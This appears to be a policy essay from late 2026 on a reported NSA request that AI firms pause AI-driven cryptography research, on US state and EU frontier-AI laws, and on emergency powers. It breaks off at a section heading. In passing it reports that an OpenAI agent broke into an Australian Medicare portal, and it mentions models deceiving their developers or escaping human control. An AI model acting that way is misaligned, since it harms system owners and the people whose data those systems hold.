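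## The NSA asks AI companies to pause cryptography research

News outlets reported that the NSA had asked leading AI companies in late 2026 to pause research into breaking encryption, because their models had become so good at it. A full public explanation of the request could be dangerous, because attackers might learn from it which systems to attack and how. By contrast, the unpublished testing framework describes a procedure, and most of it could probably be published safely.

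Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Banks, messaging services and governments depend on the same few problems, so a fast way to solve one would weaken every product built on it. A company can often patch faulty software within days, but replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years. The US government was already encouraging a move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

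### What the companies and officials have confirmed

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods, the exact dates and the names of the affected algorithms. They promised safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but did not mention a pause.

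Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. The December findings affected systems in use, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

The government had issued two notices on 2 December. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the agency also urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms and to make algorithms easier to swap. In the other notice, the NSA and two other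 federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true if the danger will grow over several years, but outsiders had no evidence to judge by. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, while the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

OpenAI's Sam Altman came closest to confirming that officials had set limits on the research. He told a podcast on 6 December that how to do such work, and who sees it when, were decisions "the government correctly has decided they get to make", according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News.

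Two days later the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quoted the agency as saying it was working with the companies to protect their models, research and staff from foreign spies. In the quoted remarks, the agency neither confirmed nor denied asking for a pause. Officials could have made these remarks sincerely even if they had asked for one, if they thought a pause in one field would protect the rest of the industry.

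### What unnamed sources say

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026). Two people told Reuters that Google had also paused, which brought its cryptography research almost to a standstill in November. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

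VandeHei traced the talks to the summer. In his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear to him whether every company had agreed to pause.

Three news organisations reported a request, so the NSA very probably made one, although the reports may have relied on some of the same people. It is less certain how completely the companies complied and what will happen next. Reuters' sources said the NSA had shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do with the models, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

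VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or say when this happened. Some may be models whose troubles were already public, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Others may never have been released, so customers would not know they existed. The June executive order does not let the NSA reject a model. If VandeHei is right, the White House's July statement that companies alone decide when to release their models was misleading. But the claim comes from a single article without named sources, and nobody outside the talks can check it yet.

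### Secrecy orders and voluntary review, 1977–1981

The NSA had tried to restrain private cryptographers before. Until the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious work in the field. Then academics in California and Massachusetts published ways for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, an engineering society, that researchers who presented cryptography papers at its conferences might be breaking arms-export rules. The agency said Meyer had acted on his own, and academics kept presenting their papers.

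That autumn George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government stop an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he discussed his invention. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later attributed the order to a bureaucratic error.

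In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers had advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to license what private researchers published about cryptography. Inman still thought the NSA needed some protection. In a speech in January 1979, he warned that unrestricted publication could make it harder to read foreign communications and protect American ones, and called for some controls.

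At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered a compulsory system but in February 1981 recommended a voluntary one, which was to work as follows:

1. The NSA would tell researchers, as narrowly as it could, which subjects it wanted to see papers on.
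2. Authors would send it their manuscripts before publication, and it would review them promptly.
3. If the agency wanted an author to change, delay or withhold a paper, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five people. The NSA's director would appoint two of them, and the President's science adviser would appoint three from names suggested by the National Academy of Sciences.
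5. The committee would give its advice, and the author would remain free to publish.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that restraints would damage research and weaken the security of civilian computers, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. The scheme was weak because a single determined author could ignore it, but this also meant that the agency had to persuade authors.

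Researchers submitted papers for several years, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. But the field grew and became more international, and many cryptographers never submitted their work. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on cipher design by Ralph Merkle, who worked for Xerox. Xerox held the paper back, but somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

| | Secrecy order, 1978 | Review scheme, 1981 | Reported request, 2026 |
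|---|---|---|---|
| What it restrained | Disclosure of one invention | Publication of papers | Research itself |
| Legal basis | Invention Secrecy Act | None, since authors took part by choice | None that officials have cited publicly |
| Review | Appeal to the commerce secretary | A committee with most members chosen outside the NSA | None reported |
| End | After a year unless renewed, except in wars and national emergencies | The author could publish at any time | None reported |

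The order Davida received was the harshest of the three for its recipient, but he had a document he could challenge, and the Act also lets inventors claim compensation. The 2026 request went further, because researchers under the 1981 scheme could keep working while the NSA read their papers.

### *Bernstein* and the licensing of encryption code

In the 1990s, courts considered whether the government could require people to get permission before publishing encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In *Bernstein v. United States*, the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 in his favour in May 1999.

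The majority held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts accept very few of these, and they require licensing schemes to have a short deadline for decisions and prompt review by a judge. But under the encryption rules, an application referred to the President could wait indefinitely, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. Officials could also refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy.

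The decision never became binding precedent. The court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The case ended in 2003 without a final answer to the constitutional question.

The reasoning would still matter if the NSA's proposals became law. A requirement to show the agency every significant finding before publication would look much like the scheme in *Bernstein*, unless it set a deadline for the agency's decision and provided for review by a judge. A request doesn't face that test, but the law on jawboning would probably help a company more here than it would have helped OpenAI over GPT-5.6, because a mathematical paper is plainly speech. A request to stop searching for attacks is a harder case, since running a model on thousands of chips looks more like conduct than speech.

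Security clearances would let officials get around much of this. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. Many people with access to highly classified information make similar promises. If AI researchers needed a clearance to do cryptography, they might have to sign away a freedom to publish that the government could not easily restrict through regulation. According to the Geo News story, officials have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

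### What a pause gains and costs

Keeping the weaknesses secret gives organisations time to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027. Most organisations will probably need longer, and until they finish, publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders.

Such secrecy can last for years. In 1974, IBM researchers working on what became the Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher, discovered a powerful general way to attack ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, after talking to the NSA, told nobody else. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method around 1990. For about fifteen years, the secret had protected American data and given the NSA an advantage, while designers elsewhere produced ciphers that the method could break.

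But keeping a finding secret is different from stopping the search for more. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, makes this distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies but opposes slowing the research, mainly because mathematical discoveries do not stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

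The best argument for pausing the research itself is the risk of theft. Foreign intelligence services target AI companies, and they cannot steal an attack that no one has developed. A pause also prevents a half-finished idea from spreading among hundreds of employees before anyone realises how dangerous it is.

However, a pause leaves the replacement algorithms less thoroughly tested just as the government is telling everyone to adopt them. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. These are separate from the secret results, and Goldwasser estimated that the new attack would need quantum computers of astronomical size. An organisation about to spend years moving to those standards would still want to know whether a stronger attack exists. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could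 hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, since standards bodies were choosing new algorithms anyway (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The possible gain in time also looks small. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Another of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The middle of 2027 is about 200 days after the companies' statement. If the estimates are right, Chinese developers could reach the same level well before even Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing their encryption. The estimates concern general ability, though. A foreign laboratory would know from the public warnings that there is something to find, but it would still need to look in the right place and have enough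 computing power.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the key. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check because, although a computer can verify the proof, human experts often have to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it means. If the secret findings only speed up attacks, a small team could overestimate the danger and push the world into an expensive rush, or miss a simple improvement that makes the danger much greater.

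The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Its codebreakers could exploit the same weaknesses its defenders would want fixed, and under the proposed rules the agency would see new ones first. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, gives two reasons for distrust. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating keys to weaken it. Castro works at a technology policy think tank that opposes the proposed restrictions.

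In December the agency told the public to replace the weakened cryptography, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. This is some evidence in the agency's favour, because an agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep quiet. But the same agency decided how serious the findings were, whether outsiders could study them and how much to tell the public.

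### Holding a secret decision to account

The NSA could disclose much about the request without revealing any weakness, including which companies it asked to pause, under what authority, and when it will reconsider. Newspapers have already reported the request, so confirming it would tell foreign governments little. Only the findings and the evidence that makes them alarming need stronger protection.

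**Cleared outside reviewers** could examine that evidence. The 1981 committee is a useful model because people outside the NSA were to choose most of its members. A modern version would need to do more than advise; for example, it could have the power to end a pause that the agency could not justify. Choosing the members would be difficult because much of the world's expertise is outside the United States. European researchers helped design several of the post-quantum standards. A panel open only to Americans with clearances would exclude some of the people most likely to notice a mistake. One of Reuters' sources also said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified.

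**Confidential reports to Congress** are easier to arrange. US law already requires the President to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Officials could argue that asking a company to stop its research is not an intelligence activity, so Congress would do better to require a report on each request within a few days. Committee members can question officials and withhold money, but they cannot easily warn the public. Before the Snowden leaks, Senator Ron Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, but he could only hint at it.

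The government already has a procedure for weighing spying against defence. When an agency discovers an unknown software flaw, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for intelligence work. The White House published the rules in 2017, and a 2019 law requires the government to give Congress yearly figures. The NSA runs the secretariat, so the procedure is not fully independent, but departments with an interest in secure commerce also take part. A similar group could decide whether AI companies should pause their research, provided it also heard from people a pause would harm.

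**Delayed publication** keeps a finding secret for a limited time, which can reduce the damage without eliminating it. In early 2017 researchers led by a Czech university told the chipmaker Infineon that its chips generated weak encryption keys. They waited about eight months before publishing, while governments and companies prepared replacements. Estonia still had to suspend the certificates on roughly 760,000 identity cards that November.

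A weakness in widely used mathematics would need a longer delay before publication than one manufacturer's mistake, and some users would miss any deadline. Publication could also expose old messages, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, according to the NSA. These are reasons to let officials ask for more time and have an independent panel decide whether to grant it. But without a publication date, organisations that have not yet replaced their encryption lose one of their strongest reasons to hurry.

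The reported rejections of unreleased models need less secrecy than the cryptography findings. A confidential report to the committees could list the developer, model, date, responsible official and legal power used, with the test results in a classified annex. The public version could give a yearly count of rejections. Congress could then find out whether the NSA had stopped one company's model and let a rival release a similar one. Developers have no reliable way to discover this.

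## State laws and the European code of practice, made in public

While the White House dealt privately with AI companies, legislators elsewhere were making rules for frontier AI in public, with bills, published drafts, hearings and votes. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws, and the European Union has a law and a code of practice that explains how to comply with it. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and only the European law lets officials take a model off the market.

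### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of its successor, *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

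The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024) reported that he had sided with most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model and was not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

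That month Newsom asked three experts to study the question: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 with a form for comments, and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders check them.

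The group received more than 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them, so the general public had little part in the process. Some respondents thought it unfair to compare AI developers with tobacco companies, because the developers already published safety reports. Others pointed out that outside evaluators had no agreed standards and struggled to get access to models. The final report added a warning that compulsory disclosure might face First Amendment challenges, and it argued more firmly against using training computation alone to decide which models to regulate. Readers can compare the draft with the final report, but the group did not say who had asked for which changes.

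### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that his office revised it after June to follow the working group's advice more closely. One addition was a requirement for yearly outside audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in July that the audits would not begin until 2030, to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow, but by September the bill no longer required them.

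| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who could change which developers it covers | State officials, including a new board | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on advice from the technology department |
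| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a repeat offence | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

In its September analysis, the committee listed thirteen ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". The full duties now applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they used internally. Contractors, who may include outside testers, lost whistleblower protection. Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they had caused harm.

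The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised the main objections. They feared that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help attackers, considered existing whistleblower law sufficient, and called even the reduced $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. SB 53 still kept its protections for employees, and it does not give companies the 60 days to correct a violation that the associations had requested.

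The last stage was much more rushed. The amendments were dated 5 September, the committee held its hearing on 11 September, and the Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 the next day. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), completed on the night of the Assembly vote, still quoted the bill's sponsors praising the attorney general's power to update the bill's scope. The amendments had deleted that power a week earlier. But anyone could read the changes before the vote, without having to rely on leaks as they did with President Trump's June 2026 order.

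KQED reported the signing under the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic supported the bill and told the legislature that it would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did. It also argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to disclose less.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

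Developers of any size that have trained a model above the threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

These rules give a company's own safety policy some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking it. They do not dictate the policy's contents. In February 2026, Anthropic could still have dropped its commitments to pause, since SB 53 requires only that a developer publish a material change within 30 days and justify it.

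SB 53's definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. A critical safety incident must involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. When OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, nobody was hurt, and no public account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach. If OpenAI had reported it, California's office could have passed the report to other state officials or the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

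SB 53 also has the fault that Newsom found in SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its strictest duties only to the richest developers. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on general measures of company size or on computation alone. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. The trade associations quoted this advice to argue that the bill should cover more developers.

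Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would keep the focus on large companies but stop using computation to decide which models the rules cover. Their example is o1, which OpenAI first released in the month of the SB 1047 veto. The model reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has longer to reason. A small version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

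A similar model today would need no report under SB 53, however capable it was. The legislature reduced the consequences of misjudging which models are dangerous, but did not solve the problem of identifying them. The consequences are smaller because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold now has to do some paperwork, whereas under SB 1047 it might have had to defend the model's release in court.

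### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

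The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier versions. Hochul and the legislators settled these terms between themselves after the bill had passed, but both houses then had to vote on them.

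New York has stricter rules than California for reporting incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules after notice and comment. Large developers must help fund this office and file a statement of their ownership and contacts with it.

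Illinois revived the audit requirement after it had failed in two other states. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo independent audits, which they must do every year from 2028. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering such audits. Developers that sell nationwide will probably have to satisfy the Illinois auditors wherever they are based. The delay until 2028 gives evaluators time to agree on standards, which METR did not have when it assessed Anthropic in 2026.

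None of these state laws lets an official stop a release. New York's comes closest, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. But the filing covers names, addresses and owners, and the office has no power to reject a model as unsafe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. If an auditor in Illinois or an official in California learned that a model was about to be released with a serious fault, they could investigate or seek a fine, but someone else would have to stop the release.

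### The European code of practice

The European Union started earlier and went further. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later added duties for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and those duties began to apply a year later. They are strictest for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk.

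The Act states these duties in general terms, so it called for a code of practice to explain how companies could fulfil them. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, authors' groups and civil society organisations. Thirteen independent experts led the work. They published three drafts, in November, December and March, and the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

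Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers had privileged access, because the experts held separate workshops with them while most other participants had far less chance to speak. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Industry complained of overreach, and Meta refused to sign the final code, claiming that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. That July, dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties.

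Complaints from both directions do not prove that the drafters found the right balance, but publishing each draft let the members of parliament point to the passage they disliked while there was still time to change it. A small developer with doubts about the White House's testing framework in August 2026 could not do the same, because it had no text to refer to.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies do not have to sign, but the Act still binds them, so Meta, which did not sign, has to show that it meets the same duties in some other way. The White House accord differs mainly in that no law backs it.

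The safety chapter requires more than the American state laws do. Signatories must normally let independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if no one is injured. This reporting rule probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, because it happened outside Europe and involved a model that OpenAI was running only internally.

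For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce them, in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can ask the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
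4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California's maximum would be $1 million per violation. The Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to answer before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

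Developers can still release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Act is not a licensing system. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A process of documents, tests and replies would probably be too slow for a fault that attackers could exploit within days.

### A federal rule that came too late

The United States had introduced its own public rule on frontier AI on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). The order addressed models that might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that might escape human control. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

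The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version on 11 September 2024. A company planning such a training run within six months, or with a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the department every quarter and then answer questions about its security and the results of its safety tests. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies at first and gave the public 30 days to comment.

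President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 131 days after the proposal, and the department never finished the rule. The department had taken 317 days to publish the proposal, more than ten times as long as it gave the public to reply, so public comment was not the main cause of delay.

The rule might not have survived even if the department had finished it before the inauguration, because the Congressional Review Act would have let the new Congress cancel a recently finished rule by simple majorities, with the President's signature. A rule completed in the spring of 2024 would have been harder to repeal, because the new administration would normally have had to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review. California and New York both adopted the order's threshold, so it remained in use after the order ended.

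### Is public process too slow?

Frazier and Rozenshtein's figure of six new models in three months, or two a month, is a rough measure of how far the technology can move while a government is making a rule. Companies released models less often in 2024, so the last column of this table is an illustration rather than a count of actual releases.

| Rule | Start | In force | Time taken | New models at two a month |
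|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 24 |
| California, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | 46 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 44 |
| EU code | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months | 20 |
| Federal reporting rule | October 2023 | Never | Abandoned after 15 months | 30 |

Legislatures are too slow to respond to a newly discovered fault in one model. None could have held a hearing and passed a law in the 18 days that the export controls on Fable 5 lasted.

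A law is slow to take effect, but afterwards it can apply to each new model immediately. A large developer that releases a model above California's threshold must publish its risk summary by the day of release, and no official has to notice the model, decide that it is worrying and call the company. Officials can arrange informal oversight quickly, but they have to arrange it again for every model.

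Much of the delay also has little to do with public participation. New York's bill waited six months for the governor's signature, three more for the amendments and another nine to take effect. The final nine-month wait was a choice that gave companies time to prepare. California's working group needed only three months to collect comments and finish its report.

Public process is therefore too slow for emergencies, but not for most routine duties such as testing, reporting and publication. A legislature could prepare for emergencies by deciding in advance who may act and under what limits, but none of the three states has done so.

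### Do the rules last?

Rules made in public are harder to undo. President Trump ended the 2023 reporting duty with a signature, but to repeal SB 53, California's legislature would have to pass another bill, with opponents watching. The state laws are too new to be strong evidence of this, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and two of the three have not yet taken effect. Rules can also be weakened after a public vote, as when New York's maximum fines fell by 90% before anyone could be liable to pay them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, though not its own powers over general-purpose models.

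The facts behind a law can also change after it passes. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to make sure they could change what a threshold measures as well as its number. The European Commission can do some of this without new legislation, by changing the threshold or designating a model below it. California gave up the equivalent power when it removed the attorney general's authority to revise the bill's scope. Its technology department must now recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

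The greatest threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the order was aimed at "the most onerous and excessive" laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

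An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example because it burdens trade between states or compels companies to speak. New York limited its Act to models that companies develop or operate in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it survive a challenge. Morrison Foerster points out that SB 53 has no such explicit limit.

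There is a reasonable case for a single national law. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states might measure training computation differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Anthropic supported SB 53 but would have preferred a federal law. California accepts the argument for uniform rules within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on the same subject. But New York copied much of California's text, so these two laws conflict much less than critics of a patchwork of state laws feared.

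Officials in both states can also let a company meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is roughly as strict or stricter. No such rule existed when Davis Polk examined the RAISE Act in 2026. If Congress overrode the state laws without writing one, developers would no longer have their main American legal duty to report dangerous incidents, and the accord that replaced it would include no promise to tell the public.

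## Proposals for a legal power to stop a model quickly

None of the American state laws lets an official stop a dangerous model, and no federal statute clearly does. In 2026 members of Congress, Anthropic and the policy analyst Martijn Rasser each proposed such a power, while OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator without one. The proposers differ in how far they trust the officials who would use the power. Legal scholars had been arguing about how far to trust officials with such powers since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

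### Three theories of emergency power

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that the executive has to act in an emergency and courts should defer to it. Officials have secret information and can change course within hours. Judges lack that information and cannot move as fast, so when they second-guess a security measure, they are as likely to block a good one as a bad one. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain modern presidents more than statutes do. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in September 2026, when it accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might manipulate Claude.

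The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that officials know more than anyone else. They often do know more about a terrorist plot, but an AI company usually knows far more about its own model than the government does. The Pentagon's first explanation of the danger from Claude rested on a technical mistake that Anthropic could have corrected in a letter. Public opinion also does little to restrain officials when they act through a telephone call that the public never hears about.

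In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposes letting the President use emergency powers alone for a week or so while Congress meets. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of legislators renewed them for about two months. Each later renewal would also last two months but would need more votes: 60%, then 70%, then 80%. After roughly six months, a little over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by voting against renewal.

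The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows why the default matters. Under the Act, an emergency continues as long as the President renews it each year, unless Congress passes a resolution to end it, which the President can veto. For more than forty years, Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Under Ackerman's plan, it would have ended once Congress stopped voting to extend it.

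The problem with Ackerman's plan is that votes measure political agreement, which can be near-unanimous just after an attack, when people are most frightened and know least. Ackerman was also thinking of national emergencies. Congress will not vote on every faulty AI model, and the June controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, before the first two-month renewal would have run out. But a statute could still use the principle by making each extension of an order harder to justify than the last.

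Vermeule's article *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) is more pessimistic about what statutes can do. Its title refers to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who held that law cannot provide for every emergency in advance. Vermeule argues that gaps in administrative law are unavoidable, because legislators cannot write precise rules for dangers they have not imagined and few judges will hold officials to a strict standard when lives may be at stake. Some gaps are "black holes", where Congress has exempted officials from legal control, as it did for most export-control decisions. Others are "grey holes", where a rule appears to bind officials but is so loose that a court can nearly always find that they obeyed it. The "good cause" exception to notice and comment can work this way.

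Even if some gaps are unavoidable, any particular gap may not be. Congress chose to shield export controls from most court review and could reverse that choice. Judges also vary in how strictly they review the government, and Judge Rita Lin applied the ordinary test of arbitrariness quite strictly to the Pentagon. Still, Vermeule's argument is useful to anyone drafting an emergency power, because it suggests setting specific limits such as "45 days", which judges have much less room to stretch than words like "adequate".

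### Three designs for an emergency order

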